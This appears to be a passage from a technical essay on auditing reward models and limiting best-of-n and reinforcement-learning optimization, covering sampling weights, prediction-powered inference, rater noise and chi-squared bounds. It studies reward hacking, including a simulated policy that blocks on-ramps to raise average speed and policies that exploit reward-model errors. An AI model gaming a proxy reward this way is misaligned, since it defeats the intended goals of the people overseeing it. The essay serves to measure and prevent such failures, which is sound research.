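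Such a sample no longer represents the base policy. To correct this, the developer weights each response by its stratum's share of all outputs divided by its share of the sample. Top responses get a weight of 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, and the others get 0.90/0.50 = 1.8. Without weights, the average rating would be 4.59 instead of 4.00, and the correlation would be 0.56 instead of 0.50. If the developer uses the weights to calculate the means, variances and covariance, both estimates are correct apart from sampling error.

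How the developer divides the labels among the strata affects precision. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark by the model's stated confidence. They simulated audits that estimated its overall accuracy from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group received the same number of checks and 2.46 points when checks were proportional to group size. The best possible allocation, which requires knowing the answers in advance, gave 2.41. Equal allocation did badly because it put many checks on confidence levels that the model rarely reported. All the estimates were nearly unbiased, even though the model's confidence was poorly calibrated, because confidence was used only to decide where to sample.

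*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) shows how large the error can be without the weights. The study compared eight conditions for an image generator that reads a short planning text before it draws, and a language model judge scored each image 0, 1 or 2. To check the judge, four people rated 168 images, seven for each combination of condition and judge score. Every condition therefore had equal numbers of low-scoring and high-scoring images in the audit, although some conditions produced far more high scores than others. Without the weights, the estimates of the judge's bias in each condition were distorted, in one of them by more than 0.38 points. With the weights, the judge scored 0.067 points below the human average, and its bias did not differ detectably between conditions.

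To see where such a distortion comes from, suppose a judge's zeros are 0.4 points too low, its ones are correct, and its twos are 0.4 points too high. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average bias appears to be zero. But if 80% of a condition's images score 2 and 10% score each of 0 and 1, the judge overrates that condition by 0.28 points on average. A developer who compares two policies' outputs in a sample balanced by score would make the same mistake.

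Weighting does not make up for a small sample. With 21 images per condition, Xu and colleagues could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points in a single condition. They then had two people rate images from four conditions for the same 40 prompts. The judge scored one condition 0.38 points higher than another, while the people scored it only 0.03 points higher. This paired comparison revealed a bias of about 0.35 points that the stratified sample had missed.

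### Prediction-powered inference

Reward-model scores cost almost nothing, so a developer with 200 rated responses can easily score 10,000 more. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the extra scores to sharpen an estimate of average quality:

estimate = average rating in the audit + λ × (average score of the unrated outputs − average score in the audit)

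The second term corrects for an audit sample whose average score happens to differ from that of all 10,000 responses. Suppose the 200 audited responses have an average rating of 4.10 and an average score 0.10 standard deviations above that of the full set. In the running example, ratings rise by 0.75 points per standard deviation of score, so λ is 0.75 and the estimate becomes 4.10 − 0.75 × 0.10, or about 4.03.

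*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. Any constant error in the scores appears in both averages and cancels. The original method sets λ to 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this treats the automated score as if it were the human label. That makes little sense for a reward model whose scores have no natural unit. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best λ from the data.

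PPI corrects an estimate of average quality, so a developer would use it to estimate how good a policy's outputs are on average, or how much better they are than another policy's. It does not correct the validity coefficient, which depends on how scores and ratings vary together and can only be estimated from responses that have both. Extra scores help only to establish how widely the scores vary. *Metric Match* (2026) instead looks for the texts to label that will best reveal the relationship between automated and human scores.

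The number of labels that PPI saves depends on the squared correlation between scores and ratings. Arawjo gives the formula

effective number of labels = N_lab / (1 − r² × (1 − N_lab/N))

where N_lab is the number of rated responses and N is the number of all scored responses. In the running example, r² is 0.25, so 200 labels are worth about 265. The relevant figure is the observed validity, not the corrected one, because rater noise remains in the average that the developer is trying to estimate. From simulations, Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63), where the labels are worth about 1.5 times as many. Below 0.2 (a correlation of 0.45), the automated scores aren't worth using. The reward model in the example falls between the two.

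### When prediction-powered inference fails or saves little

With very few labels, PPI can be worse than using the labels alone. One reason is that the developer must estimate λ from those same labels, and a badly estimated λ adds more noise than the extra scores remove. Arawjo's package, evalstats, therefore shrinks λ when the estimate is uncertain and does not report corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels per condition. Arawjo recommends at least 30. These minimums are for correcting an average, and a correlation estimated from 30 responses would still be very imprecise.

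Ignoring the human labels is even riskier. In an example with synthetic data, Arawjo compares two versions of a writing assistant, one of which produces plainer, shorter text. An automated judge that favours length scored the plainer version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, effectively no difference, even though the judge's scores agreed well with a person's (intraclass correlation 0.83). When Arawjo used 15 human labels per version to correct the scores, the plainer version was 1.43 points ahead, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32, close to the true difference of 1.5.

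High agreement can make false positives more likely. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false positives when the intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with a consistent bias and little random noise makes a spurious difference statistically significant.

Better judges save more labels, up to a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an answer is correct. They proved that no unbiased method can make n randomly sampled labels worth more than n/(1 − r²) labels. They also proved that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, in which case even unlimited automated judgments can at most double the effective number of human labels.

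For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. The judge rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones, so it is also 90% accurate. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, and each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 labels without them. A judge that approved every answer would also be 90% accurate, but its verdicts wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

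Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which using a model as a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed for a multiple-choice benchmark and for chatbot comparisons. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and was often far below two on the multiple-choice benchmark. Larger reductions are possible when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, which may be true of some tasks for which developers build reward models. Choi and colleagues found less benefit from a different method, which uses human labels to estimate how often a judge accepts correct and incorrect answers. Even under idealized conditions, it needed fewer labels than a simple random audit for only 6 of 56 model-judge pairs.

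The developer also needs new labels for each policy. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a judge's quality as the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted. On biology questions, the language model Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. A developer therefore can't use labels from an audit of the base policy to correct the average score of an optimized policy. Optimization favours outputs that the reward model overrates, so the gap between its scores and human ratings is likely to change.

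Random selection makes these corrections trustworthy. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a method whose intervals remain valid however often the developer checks the results and whenever the labelling stops. The intervals stayed valid when the automated judges were biased, when their errors correlated at 0.82, and when all the judges failed on the same 8% of cases. Poor judges only made the method less efficient. The tests used budgets of 500 to 1,500 human labels, so the results may not carry over to an audit of 200.

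### Errors in the human labels

Correction methods commonly assume that human labels contain no errors. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) notes that people make random mistakes even when the labelling rules are clear, and proposes a method that accounts for these mistakes if each item has several labels.

The harm from rater noise depends on the kind of label. With numerical ratings, errors that average zero do not bias the estimated average, but they lower r², so the scores save fewer labels. In the running example, the scores' squared correlation with true scores is 0.50, which would make each label as informative as two labels used without the scores. Rater noise halves the squared correlation to 0.25, so each label is only as informative as one and a third labels used without them.

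With yes-or-no labels, even random mistakes cause bias. If 80% of answers are correct and raters reverse one label in ten, they will mark only 74% as correct, 72% rightly and 2% by mistake. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) will estimate that 74% more precisely, not the true 80%. The developer can recover the 80% by estimating the error rate from second ratings, if raters are equally likely to reverse either label and their mistakes are independent. Any bias that all raters share will remain. If people overrate long answers, PPI adjusts the reward model's scores to match the inflated ratings.

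## What a validity estimate predicts about optimization gains

A developer who knows how well a reward model's scores track human judgment can forecast how much best-of-n will improve the outputs. If the model's scores and the true scores are jointly normal, a short formula gives the forecast. Psychologists studying hiring had worked out its main parts by the 1940s. Experimental results agree with the formula when optimization is weak but often depart from it when optimization is stronger.

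### The expected gain from best-of-n

When scores and true scores are jointly normal, a response that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected true score of ρ × (SD of true scores) × z above average. For the winner of best-of-n, the average z is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, written here as e(n), so

expected gain = ρ × (SD of true scores) × e(n)

In the running example, true scores have a standard deviation of 1.06 points on the seven-point scale. The gains in points are:

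| | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e(n) | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| Gain if ρ = 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Gain if ρ = 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Gain if ρ = 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| Gain if ρ = 1 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 2.49 |

With the example's validity of 0.71, best-of-16 raises the average true score from 4 to 5.32. Each fourfold increase in n takes four times as much computation and adds less to the score than the one before. Extra draws can make up for low validity, but only with much more computation. A reward model with a validity of 0.50 needs 64 draws to come close to what one with a validity of 0.71 achieves with 16.

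The scores don't have to be normally distributed. If true scores rise linearly with reward-model scores, the developer can replace e(n) with the average highest score among n actual draws, which requires no human labels. The validity and both standard deviations should be calculated within prompts.

### The same formula in hiring

According to Roach (1984), in *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, Hubert Brogden showed in 1946 that a test's validity is the share of the maximum attainable gain that an employer gets by using it. *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) defined that share as a separate statistic, the gain over random selection divided by the gain from perfect selection. It equals the correlation between test scores and performance if performance rises linearly with scores and the two have distributions of the same shape. An employer can calculate it directly even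 when those conditions don't hold. In Brogden's worked example, 51 people average 4.00 on a seven-point measure. The 12 in the upper category of the predictor average 4.91 and the best 12 average 6.02, so selection achieves 45% of the possible gain. Landesberg reports the same kind of figure for GPT-5, whose picks achieved 21% of the possible improvement.

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser later added the cost of testing to Brogden's work. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, give the resulting formula, which for each person hired amounts to

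gain = validity × (SD of performance in money) × (average standardized test score of those hired) − cost of testing

For best-of-n, the average test score becomes e(n), and the cost becomes the cost of generating and scoring n responses. An employer who hires the top quarter of a large pool gets people who average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean on the test, while best-of-4 averages only 1.03 because four random draws are sometimes all poor.

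In the formula, the gain depends on how much performance varies as well as on validity. In a table by Cabrera and Raju, a test with a validity of 0.25 is worth 7,243 per hire when one standard deviation of performance is worth 30,000, but a test with a validity of 0.65 is worth only 3,139 when one standard deviation is worth 5,000. Likewise, a mediocre reward model can help more on prompts where the base policy's answers vary widely in quality than an excellent one does where the answers are all about equally good.

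In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell had asked instead what proportion of the people selected would succeed. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* computes this proportion as the probability of passing both the test cutoff and the success cutoff, divided by the probability of passing the test cutoff. If success means a true score above average, then at the running example's validity of 0.71, a response's chance of success happens to equal the percentile of its reward model score. The winner of best-of-4 therefore succeeds 80% of the time, the winner of best-of-16 94% and the winner of best-of-64 98%, compared with 50% for a random response.

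Rater noise distorts this success rate but not Brogden's average gain. Among the top 10% of responses by score, 95% have above-average true scores, but only about 84% would get an above-average rating from a single rater.

### Why rater noise does not bias the forecast in points

As the derivation of Spearman's correction showed, random rating error leaves the covariance of scores and ratings alone, so

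ρ × (SD of true scores) = r × (SD of ratings)

Both sides equal 0.75 points in the running example. A developer can therefore forecast the gain from single ratings, without knowing their reliability. The 60 repeat ratings are needed only to compare the gain with the best possible one. At n = 16, the forecast is 1.32 points with or without the correction for attenuation, but the correction raises the estimated share of the possible gain from 50% to 71%.

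Mixing the two versions makes the forecast wrong. At n = 16, combining the corrected validity of 0.71 with the standard deviation of the ratings, 1.50, gives a forecast of 1.87 points, 41% too high. Combining the uncorrected validity of 0.50 with the standard deviation of true scores gives 0.94 points, 29% too low.

Noise still makes the forecast less precise. With 200 single ratings, the slope of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the 95% interval for the gain at n = 16 is about 1.0 to 1.6 points.

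The forecast also includes any bias that raters share with the reward model. In the earlier case, where 0.30 of the 0.50 covariance came from intended quality and 0.20 from a shared bias, best-of-16 would still raise ratings by 1.32 points, but only 0.79 points of that would be an improvement in intended quality. If the same raters checked the selected responses, they would still report the full 1.32-point gain because their ratings include the shared bias.

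### Why this model contains no limit

Since e(n) always increases with n, the normal model implies that more optimization always helps if validity is positive. Low validity only makes the gains smaller. For example, a reward model with a validity of 0.10 would still improve the average response by 0.25 points at n = 64.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of this result. If a score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed error, selecting for a high score raises both parts in proportion to their variances. With a validity of 0.71, the two variances are equal. The winner of best-of-64 then scores 3.52 rating points above average, but its true score is only 1.76 points above average, so the score exaggerates a real improvement. Researchers call this exaggeration regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the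 adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues observed true quality falling as optimization continued, and concluded that something other than independent normal error must be involved.

### The 2022 experiments on overoptimization

To measure the effect without paying for huge numbers of human labels, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with this gold model and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimized a policy against each, and tracked the policy's score under the gold model. All the policies and reward models were from the GPT-3 generation.

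The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Doubling the distance quadruples the KL divergence, so if the gain peaked at n = 64, it would not fall to zero until n reached nearly 900,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

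The first part of the best-of-n curve is what the normal model predicts. For n from 4 to 1,000, e(n) is always about 1.3 times d, so the model gives a nearly straight line:

gain ≈ 1.3 × ρ × (SD of true scores) × d

A validity estimate therefore predicts a, the initial slope, but gives no information about b, which determines where the gain peaks. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores stop tracking quality. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Reward models of every size performed barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

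Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain, and its gold score also began to fall at a much higher divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspect this depends on their training settings.

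These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55.

### How the gain grows with training data

Aouad and colleagues asked how much the amount of preference data matters. In their theory, if a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from the base policy, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

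√min(log M, K)

Each of the two terms separately limits the gain. A policy that stays within divergence K cannot gain more than √(2K) standard deviations of true score, however good its reward model is. The other limit comes from the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so a policy can at best use them to find the top response among those 2M. The expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows only as the square root of log M.

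To test this, they trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then ran best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score for each reward model. With noise-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest reward model, a line in log M fitted about equally well. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

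If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

The practical advice is to let the divergence budget grow with log M. A smaller budget leaves some of what the reward model has learned unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If the budget grows as fast as log M, ten times as much data would justify ten times as many draws, since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1. But the gain that the theory guarantees stops growing once the budget reaches about half of log M, which would justify only about three times as many draws. The reported fits don't show which rate is right, because they describe how high the peak is and not where it occurs. The advice also gives only a rate of growth, so a developer still needs another way to choose the first budget.

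Both studies used a reward model as the gold standard, so neither includes the errors of real raters. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiments with random noise that changed about a third of the training labels. The same pattern held, with a slightly looser fit. But they still measured the results with a noise-free gold model, and random label noise does not imitate a bias that most people share. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out another source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. Their gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which is a small example of this mismatch. With human raters, the true peak could come earlier than these curves suggest.

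### Which outputs the errors favour

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an imperfect reward model does not have to produce a peak. The damage depends on whether its errors raise the scores of the outputs that optimization selects.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise for best-of-n. They plot the average true quality of responses against their score percentile. The expected quality of the best-of-n winner is a weighted average of this curve, and the weight moves towards the top scores as n grows. At n = 64, half of the winners come from the top 1.1% of scores. They prove that the gain can fall as n grows only if the curve turns down somewhere, and that a fault confined to a top-scoring fraction of outputs has little effect until n is about one divided by that fraction.

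Take the running example's reward model and the two variants of it for which ratings stay flat or fall beyond the 90th percentile of score. The gains over random selection, in points, would be:

| Above the 90th percentile | Correlation in a random audit | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rising | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.76 | 2.12 |
| Stay flat | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
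| Fall | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.13 |

All three correlations lie within the running example's interval of 0.39 to 0.60. But with 256 draws, selection adds more than two points in one case and does worse than choosing at random in another.

A very high correlation is no protection either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible outputs:

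| Output | Share of base policy's outputs | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and quality correlate at 0.88 because the bad output is rare. Best-of-n raises average quality from 0.74 to a peak of 0.84 at n = 4. From n = 19 it does worse than random selection, and at n = 64 the average is 0.54 because most sets of 64 draws include the bad output. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the bad output over the good one even though their scores differ by only 0.02. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the ideal policy would give the bad output only 5% of the time and reach an average quality of 0.86. The bad output would become more common than the good one only if β fell below about 0.006.

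Normally distributed errors can cause a decline too, if they are larger for bad outputs than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores of each kind follow their own normal distribution. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The highest-scoring wrong answers catch up with the highest-scoring right ones at roughly

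n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in SDs)²) )

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about n = 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and at about n = 260 if it is 1.3. A right answer outscores a wrong one 71% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so pairwise accuracy hardly distinguishes the two cases. Heavy-tailed errors, which occasionally overrate an output by a huge amount, can also undo the gain at large n.

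In simulations by Gui and colleagues, a reward model whose errors were largest for the worst outputs ended up doing worse than random selection, even in one case where it ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice, at least at small n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 public reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as responses overall. The other six combinations all involved programming problems. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell six percentage points by n = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start, dropping 8 to 17 points by n = 32.

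Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure of the top eighth at identifying the combinations where a cap on n would help. Most of the reward models that failed here were poor rankers overall, so a low validity estimate would have been a useful warning. The tests could not detect faults that appear only beyond 32 draws.

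## Setting an optimization limit from a noisy estimate

The average-case forecast doesn't provide a stopping point for optimization. To set a limit, a developer who knows only the validity can use two theorems to calculate how far optimization can go before the average true score could fall below the base policy's. In the running example, the limit is 12 draws if the true validity is 0.71, but only 6 if it is 0.55, the lower end of the confidence interval.

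### A guarantee based on the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a case where a policy optimized for a score earns less true reward than the base policy, even though the score correlated positively with true reward on the base policy's behaviour. In one of their simulations, average vehicle speed was a good stand-in for short commutes as long as cars drove the way people do. A policy trained to maximize average speed made self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

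Their theorem limits how bad this can get. Let g be the rise in average score and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (g − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

In the proof, the part of the score that true quality does not explain is the standardized score minus ρ times the standardized true score. Under the base policy, this part has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − ρ². Changing the policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) of the rise in score can come from this part, and the rest must come from true quality.

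The theorem also suggests how strongly to penalize divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues maximize

average score − σ√(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The penalty is 0.87σ for each unit of √χ² at a validity of 0.50, 0.71σ at 0.71 and 0.44σ at 0.90. An audit can therefore set the penalty directly. But the guarantee may be unattainable. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves on the base policy in both score and true reward, yet the formula gives no policy a positive guarantee.

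Laidlaw and colleagues tested the chi-squared penalty on a language model, using a small reward model for the training scores and a larger one as a stand-in for true reward. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The standard deviation between training runs was also lower with the chi-squared penalty, at 0.07 compared with 0.27 for KL. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the loss from using none. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer without access to true reward could not have identified. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train directly on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

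### A sharper bound

Liu and colleagues asked which true reward would be worst for a given policy, among all those with the right correlation. The answer gives a tighter guarantee:

true gain ≥ ρ × g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

This result comes from splitting the standardized true score into ρ times the score and a remainder uncorrelated with the score. When the score rises by g, the first part rises by ρ × g, which is the average-case forecast. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), and in the worst case the policy lowers it. Raising the score by g uses up g² of the divergence, so only χ² − g² is left for lowering the remainder.

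Both guarantees reach zero at the same point, because each is positive exactly when g² > (1 − ρ²) × χ². Below that point, the newer guarantee is larger. For best-of-4 in the running example, it is 0.42 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.34 for the older one.

Both guarantees require the correlation as an input. Liu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to select it, so they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case result. For their language model this was 0.4, which is a training setting rather than a measurement. An audit with second ratings and a confidence interval can supply a measured value.

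### The limit for best-of-n

Best-of-n gives a response at score percentile u (as a fraction) a weight of n × u^(n − 1) relative to the base policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) averages the squared difference between this weight and 1 to derive the chi-squared divergence, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If scores follow a bell curve, g is e(n), as in the average-case forecast.

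The two papers apply their bounds to reinforcement learning, so the best-of-n limits below are a new calculation from these formulas. At n = 4 and a validity of 0.71, g is 1.03 and χ² is 1.29, which makes √(χ² − g²) equal to 0.48. The guarantee is 0.71 × 1.03 − 0.71 × 0.48, or 0.39 standard deviations of true score. The table converts such results to rating points:

| | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 | n = 8 | n = 12 | n = 16 | Last n with a guaranteed gain |
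|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee if ρ = 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.62 | −0.93 | 5 |
| Guarantee if ρ = 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.16 | −0.48 | −0.77 | 6 |
| Guarantee if ρ = 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 12 |
| Average-case forecast if ρ = 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.32 | No limit |

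A negative entry means that the correlation alone does not rule out a loss of that size, not that a loss is likely. At a validity of 0.71, the guaranteed gain is largest at n = 3 or 4 and is almost zero by n = 12, so a developer who cares only about that guarantee would stop at 3 or 4.

The gap between guarantee and forecast is wide because the worst case is unusual. For n = 16 and a validity of 0.71, the worst case is a reward model whose scores predict quality well until about the 82nd percentile, where responses are 1.3 standard deviations better than average. Quality then falls sharply, to 1.4 standard deviations worse than average at the 99th percentile. An audit of 200 random responses contains about 36 from above the 82nd percentile, so a plot of ratings against scores would probably reveal a collapse this large. A developer who sees no such drop has good reason to go beyond 12 draws.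 But a collapse confined to the top 1% would affect only about two of the audited responses, so it would be harder to detect.

The guaranteed gain disappears at a lower KL divergence for reinforcement learning. If scores are normal, the ideal policy under a KL penalty shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards. A shift of s standard deviations has a KL divergence of s²/2 and a chi-squared divergence of e^(s²) − 1, which grows much faster. The guaranteed gain disappears at a KL divergence of 0.63 for a validity of 0.71, 0.34 for 0.55 and 0.28 for 0.50. Best-of-12 has a KL divergence of about 1.57. It can go further because it never makes any response more than 12 times as likely, while there is no limit on how many times more likely the shifted policy can make the highest-scoring responses.

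### How errors in the estimate move the limit

Each flaw in an audit moves the validity estimate in a known direction, and the limit moves with it. In the running example, where the right limit is 12 if the estimate of 0.71 is correct, the effects are large:

| Flaw | Validity used | Limit from that value | Validity without the flaw | Limit without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater noise left uncorrected | 0.50 | 5 | 0.71 | 12 |
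| Top 10% by score treated as a random sample | 0.38 | 3 | 0.71 | 12 |
| Top and bottom 10% treated as a random sample | 0.87 | About 40 | 0.71 | 12 |
| Reliability taken as 0.33 instead of 0.50 | 0.87 | About 40 | 0.71 | 12 |
| Shared bias, with intended quality as the target | 0.71 | 12 | 0.47 | 4 |

Uncorrected rater noise makes the limit too strict. The bound treats all the variation in ratings that the score doesn't explain as something optimization might exploit, including the raters' random errors. Optimization can't exploit those errors because it has no access to the ratings that contain them. The guarantee calculated from the observed correlation is still valid, but it is weaker than necessary. At n = 4, the guaranteed rise in ratings is 0.15 points, compared with 0.42 after the correction.

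Overcorrection is more dangerous because the limit rises faster than the validity does. Bias shared by the raters also makes the limit too loose, though the guarantee would still hold for their average verdict, which includes that bias.

The combined interval for the corrected validity, 0.55 to 0.95, corresponds to limits from 6 to about 140. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold even if the estimate is too high should use the limit of 6, which comes from the lower end of the interval. Collecting more second ratings would barely change that lower end, but rating more responses would raise it if the estimate stayed at 0.71.

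It is better to correct the estimate for rater noise and then choose how cautious to be than to leave the noise in as a safety margin. The size of that margin would depend on how careless the raters were. For the same reward model, careful raters with a reliability of 0.80 would give an observed validity of 0.63, while careless raters with a reliability of 0.25 would give 0.35.

### Weighing the two mistakes

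That order follows the advice in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, which argues for estimating probabilities first and applying the costs of errors afterwards. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is to act if the probability of being right is at least

cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly holding back)

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to go from 16 draws to 256. If the running example's ratings keep rising with score, the average gain grows from 1.32 points to 2.12, so staying at 16 would forgo 0.80 points. If ratings fall beyond the 90th percentile, the average gain drops from 0.60 to −0.13, so going to 256 would lose 0.73 points. Because these losses are nearly equal, the developer should go ahead if there is at least a 48% chance that ratings keep rising.

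Average ratings may understate the harm, though, because a few dangerous answers can matter more than a slight improvement in thousands of others. If the developer counts losing a rating point as ten times as bad as missing a one-point gain, the required probability rises to 90%.

How easily the developer can reverse the decision also matters. With best-of-n, lowering n takes effect with the next response. After reinforcement learning, the developer has to return to an earlier copy of the model, and users may have relied on the bad one in the meantime. I expect most developers to accept more risk with best-of-n for this reason, although the computation it requires usually keeps n fairly small anyway.

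*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* adds that building the preference into the system can work better when people find probabilities hard to use. An engineer deciding under deadline pressure may do better with a fixed cap than with an interval and a formula.

### What an audit of the base policy can't rule out

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model that fits existing labels well can still be unreliable on the outputs that optimization will favor. The bounds above account for this through χ², but they assume the developer knows the true correlation. A small audit estimates that correlation from ordinary outputs and can miss rare ones entirely.

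How much the rare outputs matter depends on the tail of the reward model's errors, or how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a score that equals true quality plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scored outputs shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If quality is bounded and the error has an exponential tail, quality eventually stops improving but does not fall. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, the correlation among the top outputs becomes negative and further selection does harm.

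For thick-tailed errors, they suggest never selecting a fraction of outputs smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). A validity of 0.90 would allow a developer to keep about the top half, and 0.99 would allow the top 14%. Keeping the top 1% would require a validity of 0.99995. At 0.71 the formula gives about 100%, which allows no selection. This is a rough rule for an unfavourable case and may not hold for every reward model, but it shows how much the limit of 12 depends on the assumption of normal scores. Developers can avoid that assumption by using the actual average of the winning scores for g.

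Thick tails also defeat a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the base policy's scores have a thick enough tail, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence close to zero. Suppose one output in a million scores 500 standard deviations too high. A policy that gives this output once in 500 responses raises its average score by a full standard deviation, with no real improvement. Its KL divergence is only 0.013, but its chi-squared divergence is 4, which is far too large to guarantee a gain at a validity of 0.71. A chi-squared limit would therefore have flagged the change.

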